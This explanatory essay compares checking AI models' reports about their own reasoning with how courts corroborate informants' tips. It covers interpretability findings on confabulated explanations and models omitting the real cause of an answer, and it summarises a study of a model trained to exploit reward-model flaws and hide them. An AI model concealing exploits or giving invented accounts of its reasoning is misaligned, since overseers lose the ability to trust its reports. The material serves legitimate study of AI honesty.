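# Corroborating what AI systems report about their own internals: police practice with informants and the problem of independent sources

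## Why a model's account of itself needs checking

Language models, the AI systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily give fluent answers when users ask how they solved a problem, whether they are unsure, or what they are trying to achieve. Such an answer is a self-report, a statement by an AI system about its own reasoning, internal states, goals or dispositions. Corroboration is support for a statement from evidence that does not depend on the person or system that made the statement. Police look for corroboration when an informant gives them a tip, and researchers who study the insides of language models now have tools that might supply it for self-reports.

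### A sum and its explanation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the total by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other used only the last digits. The model had memorised the addition table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is what the model answered.

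The researchers then asked the model how it had got there. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. Part of this is close to the truth, since the model did look up 6 and 9, but the trace showed an estimate of the total where the reply described a carry. Nor had the model changed its method for the occasion. The team also traced the 95 in the longer conversation, the one that included the question, and found the same features at work. (A feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to some recognisable property, such as a number ending in 9.)

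The trace is good evidence but incomplete. The team studied a substitute model, built from more legible parts to reproduce Claude's internal activity, and reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A carrying procedure could have run in some part of the computation that the substitute missed. The team did test one component in Claude itself. The table entry for 6 and 9 also becomes active when Claude fills in the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where 1959 plus 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the entry supplies the last digit.

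Work on other models also casts doubt on a model's claim that it adds by carrying. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) says that the open model Llama-3.1-8B adds by representing numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 and choosing the total on which all the circles agree. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites several groups that found only rules of thumb in large models, with behaviour that does not fit carrying from right to left. It also reports that a small network trained on multiplication learned an explicit carry when given a suitable number format. Networks of this type can therefore carry, but the large ones apparently do arithmetic without it.

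### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text, so that the list for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. The second transforms the list at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, explains that both parts add their results to the existing list. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

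Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes a text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out. The estimate of 92 and the final 5 existed only in the activations, so a user who reads the conversation sees "95" and, later, the model's explanation about carrying.

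The adding procedure came from training, not from a programmer. Training adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that fix how each layer transforms its input, so that the model gets better at predicting text. Any procedure that gave the right digits after "36+59=" would do. The model also had to predict how people answer when asked how they did a sum, and people write about carrying the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests this as a possible reason why the model's account of its adding doesn't match what it does. Later training may make the mismatch worse. Barez and colleagues note that rewarding a model for helpful answers can also reward convincing explanations that have no basis in what the model did.

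The model also writes its explanation after it has produced the answer. When it writes about carrying, it is processing text that already contains the user's question and the 95. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that nothing guarantees that this later computation accesses the activations behind the answer. It may, because attention lets the model draw on earlier positions, but it could also put together a plausible story from the visible question and answer.

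Eftekharizadeh measured how large the mismatch can be when the cause of an answer is known. The experiment added a sentence to the front of multiple-choice questions, stating that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, the added sentence raised the rate at which three small open models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their choices. In three of the four models tested, the explanation credited the expert in 1.8 per cent of items or fewer, and in the fourth it did so in 6.4 per cent. Eftekharizadeh notes that the explanations left out the main cause, but that the text alone cannot show whether a model used the expert's opinion while composing its explanation without mentioning it.

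### Four ways to get the same sentence

The sentence about carrying the one could be a true report, but only if the model did carry and the carrying caused the sentence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) treats these as separate requirements, accuracy and grounding. Accuracy means the report correctly describes the internal state. Grounding means the report depends on that state, so that changing the state would change the report. If a model carried but described its method by reciting a textbook, its report would be accurate but not grounded.

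A model's account of itself could also be a confabulation, an honest but invented account. People confabulate too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment, published by Johansson and colleagues in 2005, in which participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Their accounts differed little in wording from accounts of real choices, and the experimenters could tell the two apart only because they had recorded the original decision. But in a later study by Rebouillat and colleagues, which Šekrst and Geld also describe, people's reports drew partly on real internal evidence and partly on misleading feedback,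 and the feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

A third possibility is that the model learned the report from human text. This overlaps with confabulation, but a confabulating model infers what might have happened from the case in front of it, while a learned report is a stock description that would be much the same whatever the model had done. The addition case looks most like a learned report. The distinction matters in practice because any other model trained on similar text will have learned the same stock description.

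Last, the sentence could be a deliberate falsehood, in the limited sense that the model has the relevant information but has been trained to write something else. This seems unlikely for the sum, and nobody has suggested it, but Marks and colleagues did train a model to conceal something. They trained it to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and penalised it for mentioning those flaws. Lindsey and colleagues then looked inside the model and found a feature representing the flaws. It was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text appeared outside a conversation. The concealed information also affected what the model wrote. One of the model's odd habits was to follow a requested poem with a rhyme about the poem, and when the team suppressed the features connected with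 the flaws, the probability of that extra rhyme fell from about 48 to about 12 per cent.

### What police do with a tip

A detective who takes a call from an informant has much the same problem. Informants pass information about crimes to the police, often from inside the circle involved and often in return for money or a lighter sentence. The tip might be that a certain man keeps drugs in a certain flat. The caller may have seen the drugs, but may also have inferred them from visitors at odd hours, be repeating a local rumour, or want a rival arrested. These tips can all sound the same over the telephone, and acting on a false one can lead officers to search an innocent person's home. So police usually look for outside evidence before they search a home, and courts ask how the informant came to know and whether the informant tends to tell the truth.

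Forensic psychiatry has a similar rule, which one clinician has applied to an AI system. *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* (2026) criticizes a psychodynamic assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview for relying heavily on the model's self-reports. According to this reply, forensic trainees learn early to compare a subject's account with other sources, and the profession considers an assessment based on self-report alone untenable, however articulate the subject. The rule is relevant to language models because they are articulate about nearly everything.

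### Where support could come from

A model's behaviour is often a poor check on its account of itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models' claims about themselves as increasingly hard to verify from behaviour alone. Investigators can also examine a model's internal activity directly, which police cannot do with an informant.

Investigators have three main kinds of tool. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to detect one property from a model's activations, such as whether a column in a sum receives a carry. An activation reader turns activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one example, the natural language autoencoder, which gives a short English description of a single activation. In an intervention, investigators change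 a model's input or activations to see whether its output or report changes, as with the swap in the *Polymer* citation. They can also put the question to a different language model.

Probes and interventions can lead to different conclusions about the same claim. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for carrying in Olmo-3-7B, an open model, as it added numbers of up to six digits. Probes could recover the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then tried to switch a carry on or off inside the model, using 64 pairs of problems in which the switch should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. The more successful method produced the predicted answer in 12.5 per cent of cases in the finished model and 1.6 per cent in a version from an earlier stage of training. The other method never produced it. If this model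 reported that it had carried the one, the probe results would support the report. The intervention results would neither support nor refute it because, as Dalton acknowledges, the experiments may have targeted the wrong part of the network.

Barez and colleagues recommend testing a model's self-reports against interventions, probes and other methods. But even if several separately built sources agree with the model, its report is not necessarily verified, because agreement can mislead in two ways.

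Even when other sources confirm a model's claim, the model may have had no way of knowing what it reported. If those sources are sound, the claim is true, but the model was right by luck, which is no reason to trust its next claim. Investigators can't always check that next claim. Šekrst and Geld observe that for hidden objectives and strategic deception, the truth is known only when researchers have planted it in a test model, so investigators have no known answer to check against for a model in ordinary use.

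The sources may also not be independent. Three callers who name the same suspect are worth little more than one if they all heard the name from the same man. Barez and colleagues report that researchers usually build the models that explain activations from a copy of the model under study. The natural language autoencoder uses two such copies, and its early training relied on summaries that Claude wrote. The part that writes the descriptions is a full language model, so it can add inferences that go beyond the activation. In the case of 36 and 59, its description might well include carrying the one because its training text teaches addition that way, and a second language model's description might too. Both would then support Claude's false report, which also came from what it learned from human text.

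## How police and courts check an informant's tip

American courts have often had to decide how much outside support an informant's tip needs before the police may act on it. They start from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on probable cause, supported by oath. Probable cause for a search means a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. An officer who wants a warrant sets out the grounds in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and takes it to a magistrate, who may be a judge or a minor official with no legal training. If the grounds include a tip, the magistrate weighs it together with whatever the police have confirmed independently.

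In nearly all the leading cases, the police had caught the defendant with evidence such as drugs or a gun, so the informants were mostly right. The defendant asks the court to exclude the evidence because the search was unlawful, and the court judges the tip by what the officers knew before they searched. People searched on a false tip have no evidence to exclude, so few of them appear in the law reports. Justice William O. Douglas worried about them in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Draper v. United States* (1959), writing that if an informer's word was enough to make a guilty man's arrest legal, it would also protect officers who took an innocent one to jail. The opinions are a good guide to how judges reason about tips, but nobody can tell from them how often a tip that meets the legal standard is false.

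### How the informant knows, and whether to believe it

In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an affidavit that gave almost no detail. Two Houston officers swore that they had "received reliable information from a credible person" and believed there were narcotics in a certain house. A justice of the peace issued a search warrant. When the officers forced their way in, they caught Aguilar trying to get rid of a packet of heroin, and he received a 20-year sentence.

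The Court reversed the conviction. It held that the officers should have told the magistrate some of the circumstances that led the informant to conclude that the drugs were in the house, and some of the circumstances that led them to conclude that he was credible or his information reliable. Lawyers came to call this the two-pronged test. One prong is the informant's basis of knowledge, which is how he came to know what he reports. The other is his veracity, which is whether he tends to tell the truth. Justice Arthur Goldberg wrote for the Court that, based on the affidavit, the informant might only have suspected that Aguilar had drugs.

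Goldberg also described how police could exploit such bare wording if courts accepted it. An officer can't get a warrant by swearing to a mere hunch. But the officer could mention the hunch to a colleague, who could then swear to having received reliable information from a credible person. The magistrate would think two people supported the claim, although the colleague had added no evidence.

For contrast, the opinion reprints an affidavit that the Court had approved in 1960. A Washington detective swore that his source had bought drugs in a certain apartment many times, most recently the day before. The source had seen where the two residents kept their heroin: on their persons, under a pillow, on a dresser or on a window ledge. These details gave the source's basis of knowledge. Other details supported the source's veracity. The source had given the detective correct information before,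 other sources had told the police the same thing, and both residents had admitted using drugs and had shown their needle marks.

A tip is harder to judge when it fails the test but the police have confirmed part of it. In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an FBI investigation of William Spinelli, whom agents suspected of taking illegal bets. They followed him on five days in August 1965 and saw him drive from Illinois into St. Louis, park by an apartment building and, on one day, enter a particular apartment. The telephone company told them the apartment had two telephones under another person's name. An informant, whom the agents called reliable without giving a reason, had said that Spinelli was taking bets on those two numbers.

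This was not enough for a warrant. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the informant had not explained how he knew, and that anyone could have picked up a story with so little detail from a remark in a neighbourhood bar. The agents' own work showed at most that Spinelli could have used the telephones for something. Evidence at his trial indicated that he spent part of those afternoons at his stockbroker's office. Under Harlan's strict rule, a tip that the police have partly confirmed must be as trustworthy as one that would pass both prongs without confirmation.

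### What a confirmed detail can prove

Harlan accepted that an informant need not always explain how he knows something, because a tip sometimes contains details that a person could hardly have without good access to the facts. His benchmark for such detail was the tip in *Draper*. On 7 September 1956 a paid informant named Hereford told Marsh, a federal narcotics agent in Denver, that James Draper had gone to Chicago by train the day before and would return on the morning of the 8th or the 9th with three ounces of heroin. Hereford described Draper's build, his light raincoat, brown slacks and black shoes, and said that Draper would be carrying a tan zipper bag and habitually walked fast.

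Marsh watched the trains from Chicago on the 8th and saw nobody who fitted the description. On the 9th a man who matched it exactly got off and walked quickly towards the exit. Marsh arrested him and found heroin in the man's left hand, which was in his raincoat pocket, and a syringe in the bag. The heroin weighed 865 grains, or about two ounces, so Hereford had overstated the amount.

Marsh could vouch for Hereford's veracity, because Hereford's information had always been accurate, but not for his basis of knowledge. Hereford had never said how he knew, and he died four days after the arrest. The Court upheld the arrest anyway. It reasoned that Marsh had confirmed every part of the tip except the heroin, and so had reasonable grounds to believe that the heroin was there too.

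In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Spinelli*, Justice Byron White questioned how nine confirmed facts could make a tenth more probable. Raincoats and zipper bags have no connection with heroin, and nobody would arrest a stranger merely for getting off the same train in the same clothes. The nine facts could help only by showing that the source was reliable, and White thought they sometimes showed very little about that. If an informant reports gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then accurately describes Apartment 201, being right about 201 hardly makes him more believable about 607. An informant might also say that there are narcotics in a locked safe in Apartment 300, and the apartment manager might confirm everything except what is in the safe. White doubted that this would make the narcotics appreciably more likely, since the informant could have heard about the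 safe from someone else or guessed at its contents.

Draper's arrival was a better case because travellers usually tell only the people meeting them which train they will take and what they will wear. Whoever had those details was probably part of the plan or had talked to someone who was. White argued that confirming some details of a tip helps most when the informant would have learned the unconfirmed detail by the same route. When the routes differ, an account can be right about the details that were checked and wrong about the rest, as Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 was right about the digits but wrong about the carry.

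### The letter about Lance and Sue Gates

The rule that federal courts now follow comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). On 3 May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, received an anonymous handwritten letter about a married couple, Sue and Lance Gates. The writer said that they lived entirely by selling drugs, named their street, and said they lived in a condominium. According to the writer, Sue usually drove their car to Florida, left it there for someone to load with drugs, and flew home. Lance then flew down and drove the car back. The writer said that Sue was driving down that day, that Lance would follow in a few days and return with over $100,000 worth of drugs in the trunk, and that the couple had over $100,000 worth more in their basement.

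A detective named Mader investigated the letter. State records showed that Lance Gates had an Illinois driving licence, and an informant with access to financial records found a more recent address. A police officer at O'Hare Airport told Mader that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach, Florida, for 5 May. Mader then asked the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to watch the flight. Its agents reported that Gates landed, took a taxi to a Holiday Inn and went to a room in the name of Susan Gates. At seven the next morning he left with an unidentified woman. They drove north in a Mercury with Illinois plates, on a highway that travellers to Chicago often use. The plates were registered to another car that Gates owned.

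Mader put all this in an affidavit, attached the letter, and obtained a warrant for the house and the car. The couple reached home at 5:15 a.m. on 7 May, about 22 hours after leaving Florida. The waiting police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, and more marijuana and weapons in the house.

Three levels of Illinois courts excluded all of it. The Illinois Supreme Court treated the two prongs as separate requirements and found that the letter met neither, because nothing showed that the writer was honest or how the writer knew. The court also thought that Mader's work could not make up for this, because he had confirmed only innocent activity, such as flying to Florida and driving home.

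The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, agreed that the letter alone would not have been enough and that veracity and basis of knowledge were highly relevant. But he rejected the requirement that a tip pass on each one separately. He wrote that a magistrate should consider the "totality of the circumstances", in which a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on the other. If an informant has an unusually good record of predicting a certain kind of local crime, failing once to explain his source should not invalidate his tip. A tip from an informant with doubtful motives deserves more weight if he describes a crime in detail and says he saw it himself.

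Rehnquist's reasons were largely practical. Magistrates are often not lawyers, and officers write affidavits in a hurry. People who send anonymous tips seldom explain how they know things, and the police can't look up the record of someone they can't identify, so a strict test would make such tips almost useless. He also thought some courts had become absurdly demanding. In one Illinois case, an informant of proven reliability saw a white powder that an occupant of the premises told him was cocaine. The informant had seen cocaine many times and thought the powder looked like it. A court struck down the warrant because the affidavit did not explain how anyone could tell the powder from sugar or salt.

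Rehnquist found the trip suspicious even without the letter. Florida was a well-known source of drugs, and Gates had flown there, stayed one night and started straight back in a family car that was waiting for him. The trip also supported the letter. Its writer had known the couple's travel plans in advance, probably from the Gateses or from someone they trusted, and a person with such access might well know about the drugs. Rehnquist admitted that a talkative neighbour or a travel agent could also have known the plans, but probable cause did not require him to rule that out.

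Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, pointed out an error in the letter. It said that Sue would fly home after leaving the car, but Mader's affidavit placed her in the car, heading north. Stevens thought the error mattered for three reasons. First, the predicted itinerary always kept one of the couple in Bloomingdale, as if to guard something, so the fact that both were in Florida weakened the claim that their basement was full of drugs. Second, it would have been odd for Sue to drive to Florida, leave the car and fly straight back, but there was nothing unusual about a husband joining his wife at a motel and driving home with her, on a highway that Stevens noted also leads to Disney World. Third, a material error in an anonymous letter was a reason not to rely on it to justify entering a private home.

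The majority answered that informants need not be infallible. That is fair, since a real acquaintance of the couple could easily have been wrong about who would travel how. But Stevens had a stronger point, which was that the sequence of travel that was hard to explain innocently had not happened, and most of what remained would also fit a short holiday. He suspected that his colleagues were reading the affidavit in the light of the 350 pounds of marijuana, which the magistrate had not known about. The magistrate could not have considered the 22-hour drive either, because it came after the warrant.

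Justice White agreed with the result in *Gates* but not with the new test. He argued that if an informant's honesty could make up for a missing basis of knowledge, an honest police officer's should too, yet the U.S. Supreme Court had always refused to accept an officer's unsupported belief. The majority still refused to accept it. An affidavit as bare as the one in *Aguilar* still fails, so the basis of knowledge still matters to some extent.

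*Gates* also sets only a federal minimum. White noted that Illinois remained free to keep the older test under its own constitution, and several states have kept it. Massachusetts did so in *Commonwealth v. Upton* (1985) because its judges considered the federal standard too shapeless and permissive. New York followed in *People v. Griminger* (1988), preferring a fixed structure that later courts could review. Washington's supreme court insisted in *State v. Jackson* (1984) that each prong guards against a different failure. Police work can make up for a weak tip in Washington only if it supplies the missing element. Tennessee adopted the two prongs in 1989 but gave them up in 2017.

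### Innocent facts and inside facts

The Illinois judges had complained that Mader confirmed nothing criminal. Rehnquist replied that every detail Marsh confirmed at the Denver station was innocent too, and that requiring police to witness the crime before they could get a warrant would set a standard far higher than probable cause. He thought courts should consider how suspicious the conduct was, whether or not it was lawful. That seems right, but innocent and incriminating details support a tip in different ways. If officers see a suspect hand over a packet for cash, they have some evidence of dealing even if the informant is a liar. If they see him board a plane, they have learned mainly that the informant knew about the plane, and they still have to reason from that knowledge to the crime.

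The strength of that reasoning depends on who else could have known the details. In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished facts that anyone could have observed from predictions that only an insider could have made. An anonymous caller had told the police in Montgomery that a woman named Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment at a certain time, in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken right taillight. The caller said she would drive to Dobey's Motel with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. Two officers found the car outside the building. They saw a woman come out empty-handed, get in, and take the most direct route to the motel, a four-mile drive with several turns. They had a patrol car stop her just before she got there.

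The Court gave little weight to the car and its taillight, because anyone walking past could have described them. It relied on the caller's knowledge of what White was about to do. Few people know another person's itinerary, and someone who does is more likely to know about that person's crimes. The justices called the case close and upheld the stop only because a brief stop requires less suspicion than a search warrant.

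Stevens dissented again. He pointed out that millions of people leave home at about the same time each day for a destination their neighbours know, but the neighbours have no idea what is in their briefcases. White, he suggested, might have worked the evening shift at the motel. Anyone with a grudge against her would have known enough to make the call, and so would a police officer with a hunch. The officers' findings partly support his objection. The attaché case, which White let them open, contained marijuana and no cocaine. They later found only three milligrams of cocaine in her purse, roughly a nine-thousandth of an ounce. The caller was right that White had illegal drugs with her, but was much more accurate about her movements than about what she was carrying.

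Ten years later, in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a tip that contained no predictions. An anonymous caller had told the Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a particular bus stop and carrying a gun. Officers found three young Black men there, one of them in a plaid shirt. They saw no gun and nothing threatening. One officer frisked the boy in the plaid shirt, who was ten days short of 16, and took a gun from his pocket. The other frisked his two companions, whom the caller had not accused of anything, and found nothing.

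The justices held unanimously that the search was unlawful. Florida argued that the tip had proved reliable because the caller had accurately described the boy, his shirt and the bus stop. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered that these details were reliable only in the limited sense that they helped the police find the person the caller meant. A tip must be reliable "in its assertion of illegality", and an accurate description of his shirt did not show that the caller knew what was in the boy's pocket.

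This requirement exists because a caller who had seen the gun and a caller who had made it up could both have seen the shirt from across the street and described it correctly. Finding the shirt could not help the police tell one caller from the other. A correct prediction can help, because a stranger inventing a story is unlikely to get it right. The same problem applies to a language model's report on its own reasoning. Confirming that the model was adding 36 and 59 would identify the event the report is about, but a true report and an invented one would both pass that check.

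In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the Court upheld a stop based on a tip that contained no predictions, by five votes to four. An emergency caller reported that a silver Ford pickup had just run the caller off a highway, and gave its number plate, location and direction. About 18 minutes later, officers found the truck about 19 miles further along the road. They followed it for about five minutes and saw nothing wrong with the driving, then stopped it and found 30 pounds of marijuana. The majority reasoned that a person who reports being run off the road is claiming to have been there, which supplies a basis of knowledge that the caller in *J.L.* never gave. It also reasoned that the caller had little time to make up a story, because the report came soon after the event, and that the emergency system's ability to trace callers discourages lies.

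Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the dissenters, replied that anyone who saw the truck could have given its plate and direction. The only evidence on whether its driver was drunk was five minutes of faultless driving, which suggested he was sober. The majority answered that drivers take more care when they notice a police car behind them. That may be true, but then good driving could not have counted for much in the driver's favour, even though bad driving would certainly have counted against him. The outcome is hard to reconcile with *J.L.* unless the main reason to trust the tip was the caller's implicit claim to have been an eyewitness, which the police had no way to check.

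### Two informants in Baltimore

Police may also have a second informant. In *United States v. Lalor* (1993), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a Baltimore warrant that began with tips from two confidential informants. In late November 1989, the first told police that a man called "Jamaican John" was selling cocaine around a junction and that buyers reached him by pager. The informant believed that he lived on Waverly Way and said that he drove a blue Dodge Daytona with the number plate "Thumpur". About three weeks later, the second informant also said that Jamaican John sold cocaine at the junction, and claimed to have bought it from him many times. This informant said that Jamaican John lived with his girlfriend in the apartment complex that includes Waverly Way.

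Police work supported both accounts. An officer saw the Dodge parked on Waverly Way. Another officer stopped it in traffic, and the driver identified himself as John Lalor of 1572 Waverly Way. A drug squad officer knew Lalor by his nickname. Six days before the search, police had arrested him for possessing cocaine with intent to distribute.

Lalor argued that the police had confirmed only innocent facts. The court disagreed, and gave several reasons for believing the informants. The second informant had a clear basis of knowledge because he or she had bought the drugs. The informants' accounts supported each other, and the police had confirmed the car, the address and the nickname. The recent arrest mattered most, because it was evidence of drug dealing that did not depend on either informant.

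The court nevertheless found the warrant invalid. Two sources and a good deal of police work gave good support to the claim that Lalor sold cocaine, but nothing in the affidavit connected the cocaine with the apartment the police wanted to search. The sales had taken place at a road junction, and neither side's lawyer could tell the judges how far that was from the apartment. Lalor lost his appeal only because of the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence from a defective warrant if the officers reasonably relied on the warrant.

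The agreement between the informants may have contributed less than it seems. The Fourth Circuit compared *Lalor* with *United States v. Kolodziej* (1983), in which another federal appeals court excluded evidence from a search. The two informants in *Kolodziej* told matching stories and admitted to crimes of their own in telling them, but the police had no outside confirmation. In *Lalor*, the police did have outside confirmation. The Fourth Circuit did not discuss whether the two informants in *Lalor* knew each other or had talked, although that would affect how much their agreement was worth as evidence.

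### How sure the police and the courts have to be

How much support a tip needs depends on what the police want to do. Officers need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly in the street. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court described this as more than a hunch, but considerably less than proof that wrongdoing is more likely than not. It is also less than probable cause, which officers need for an arrest or a search warrant and which the Court has declined to quantify. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, by far the most demanding of the three standards.

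An anonymous tip generally needs some corroboration even to justify a stop. The police had enough in Vanessa White's case but too little in the Miami bus stop case, and in *Navarette* the circumstances of the call made up for the lack of it. A known informant's tip can justify a stop with less corroboration, because the police can assess his reputation and he may have to answer for a false report. Federal law does not formally require corroboration for probable cause. The word of an informant with a good record who says he saw the drugs himself may be enough. Corroboration becomes necessary when the magistrate can't tell how the informant knows or whether he is honest, and it then has to make up for whatever is missing.

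The rules are different at trial, because the court can usually hear from the witness directly. Draper had argued that Marsh should have ignored Hereford's tip as hearsay, a second-hand statement that a jury could not have considered. The Supreme Court rejected this because finding grounds for an arrest and proving guilt have different rules of evidence. An informant whose word helped to obtain a warrant must normally testify in person before a jury can rely on that word to convict, and the defence can cross-examine him. Under American law, the jury can then usually convict on his testimony alone if it believes him beyond reasonable doubt. There are exceptions for testimony that legislators have thought especially risky. The Constitution requires two witnesses to the same act for treason, unless the accused confesses in open court, and California and New York do not allow a conviction on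 the word of an accomplice alone.

Scotland does require corroboration for a conviction, however convincing a single witness may be. The prosecution needs evidence from at least two sources that a crime took place and that the accused committed it, though the second source need not be another eyewitness. In 2011 a review by the judge Lord Carloway recommended abolishing the rule, mainly because it kept many sexual offences, which seldom have other witnesses, from reaching trial. The Scottish government included abolition in a bill but dropped the proposal in 2015 after strong opposition from lawyers and judges. A 2025 act abolished the "not proven" verdict, a second form of acquittal, and raised the jury majority needed for a conviction to two-thirds, but kept the corroboration rule.

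Scottish judges have widened what counts as corroboration. In 2023 a bench of seven held that a complainer's distress, seen by another person soon after an alleged rape, could corroborate the complainer's account of the rape. An earlier ruling had allowed such distress to support only the claim that the complainer had not consented. In 2024 a bench of nine overturned a 1938 decision and held that what a complainer told someone soon after the event could also corroborate the complainer's account, including who the attacker was. In these cases the supporting witness saw or heard the complainer but not the crime, so part of the support comes from the person whose account needs it.

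## How several informants can turn out to be one source

In the leading English case, *R v Baskerville* (1916), the court held that corroboration must come from outside the witness whose evidence needs it. The case concerned accomplices, people who take part in a crime and then give evidence against someone else. Alexi's *What constitutes corroboration in a sexual assault case?*, a note on Canadian law, quotes the definition of corroboration as "independent testimony" that connects, or tends to connect, the accused with the crime.

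Evidence can fail this test in two ways. A shopkeeper who proves that a robbery took place does not corroborate an accomplice who names Smith as the robber, because that evidence does not point to Smith. A friend who heard the story from the accomplice does not corroborate it either, because the story still has only one source. In *Hubin v. The King* (1927), the Supreme Court of Canada applied the test to a girl's accusation and required evidence independent of her. The recent Scottish rulings depart from that standard by letting a complainer's own words to a friend count as corroboration.

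Independence is hard to judge from testimony alone. Two witnesses can be strangers and tell the story in different words, yet still have got it from the same person. Shared sources like this have misled police, courts and intelligence services in at least five ways, and for each, a question could have exposed the problem.

### Who talked to whom?

A jail informant is a prisoner who testifies, often in the hope of leniency, that a fellow prisoner confessed to him. Such a confession is easy to invent, and prisoners who share a wing can agree on a story. The *Informant Testimony Report* of the California Commission on the Fair Administration of Justice describes the evidence the commission heard in 2006 from Dennis Fritz, a former teacher from Oklahoma. Courts there had convicted Fritz and another man, Ron Williamson, of a rape and murder, mainly on the word of jail informants. DNA tests later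 cleared both men.

In 2011, California's legislature barred convictions based on the uncorroborated testimony of a jailed informant. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* prints the rule, section 1111.5, in full. As in *Baskerville*, the corroboration must connect the defendant with the crime. A second jailed informant can provide it only if the side calling him shows that he has probably not communicated with another jailed informant about the subject of his testimony.

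The side that relies on the informants' agreement, usually the prosecution, therefore has to show that it is genuine. The prosecution is also better placed to find out who shared a cell with whom. In *Lalor*, the Baltimore case, nobody had to show this for the two informants.

But the rule covers only conversations between jailed informants. Two prisoners who have never met could both have read about the crime in a newspaper, or heard about it from the same detective. The rule also doesn't cover accomplices, who may want leniency just as much. California does not let one accomplice corroborate another, but the California Court of Appeal held in *People v. York* (2015) that an accomplice and a jailed informant can corroborate each other. A defendant named Huggins had argued against this in an earlier case where, according to FindLaw, both witnesses were testifying in exchange for leniency.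 The court declined to add a restriction that the legislature had not written, so the prosecution need not show that an accomplice and an informant have never discussed the case.

### Who supplied the detail?

Police often keep some facts about a crime from the public so that they can recognise a true confession. If a suspect knows something that only the killer and the investigators could know, such as how the victim died, he was probably there. Judges reasoned similarly about the anonymous letter in *Gates*, whose writer knew the couple's travel plans. The inference from a confession fails if the suspect learned the detail from the investigators.

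North Carolina sentenced Henry McCollum and Leon Brown, half-brothers with intellectual disabilities, to death for the 1983 rape and murder of a child. The police said that each had separately described the crime, including how the killer had suffocated the victim. In 2014 DNA tests cleared both men and pointed to someone else. The Death Penalty Information Center's *False and Contaminated Confessions Prevalent in Death Row Exonerations* quotes the law professor Brandon Garrett, who concludes that the police must have told the brothers these facts. The confessions agreed because they had the same source, whether or not the brothers ever discussed the case.

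Garrett calls this contamination and studied it in *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010) and *Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (2015). Of the first 250 people in the United States cleared by DNA tests after conviction, 40 had falsely confessed. Garrett found that 38 of those confessions contained details that supposedly only the culprit could have known. Another 26 false confessions came to light over the next five years, and 24 of them contained such details.

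The share is probably lower among false confessions in general, because Garrett's sample includes only people who were convicted, and a false confession full of accurate detail is more likely to end in a conviction than a vague one. Contamination is also usually inferred. Detectives denied disclosing anything in 13 of the 14 recent cases that went to trial, and few recordings exist to settle the matter. An innocent suspect might have picked up the details from the press, or the police might have written the whole confession themselves. Either way, the details would not show that the suspect had been at the scene.

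Officers can give away facts without meaning to. Interrogations lasted more than three hours in 61 of the 66 cases, and Garrett describes how police put a series of increasingly incriminating accounts to a suspect. Some officers feed suspects facts deliberately, although their training forbids it. One confession seems to have changed as the police's evidence changed. In Michigan, Jamie Lee Peterson confessed to a murder, and DNA tests later excluded him. He then confessed to committing it with another man. According to his lawyer, nobody had mentioned this man before the test results.

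A suspect can also know a detail for an innocent reason. Police claimed that Anthony Johnson, whose girlfriend had been stabbed to death, told them he would not have killed her "with the pick and fork". Johnson testified that an officer had told him about the stabbing on the way to the station. He already knew she kept an icepick and a fork under her pillow for protection.

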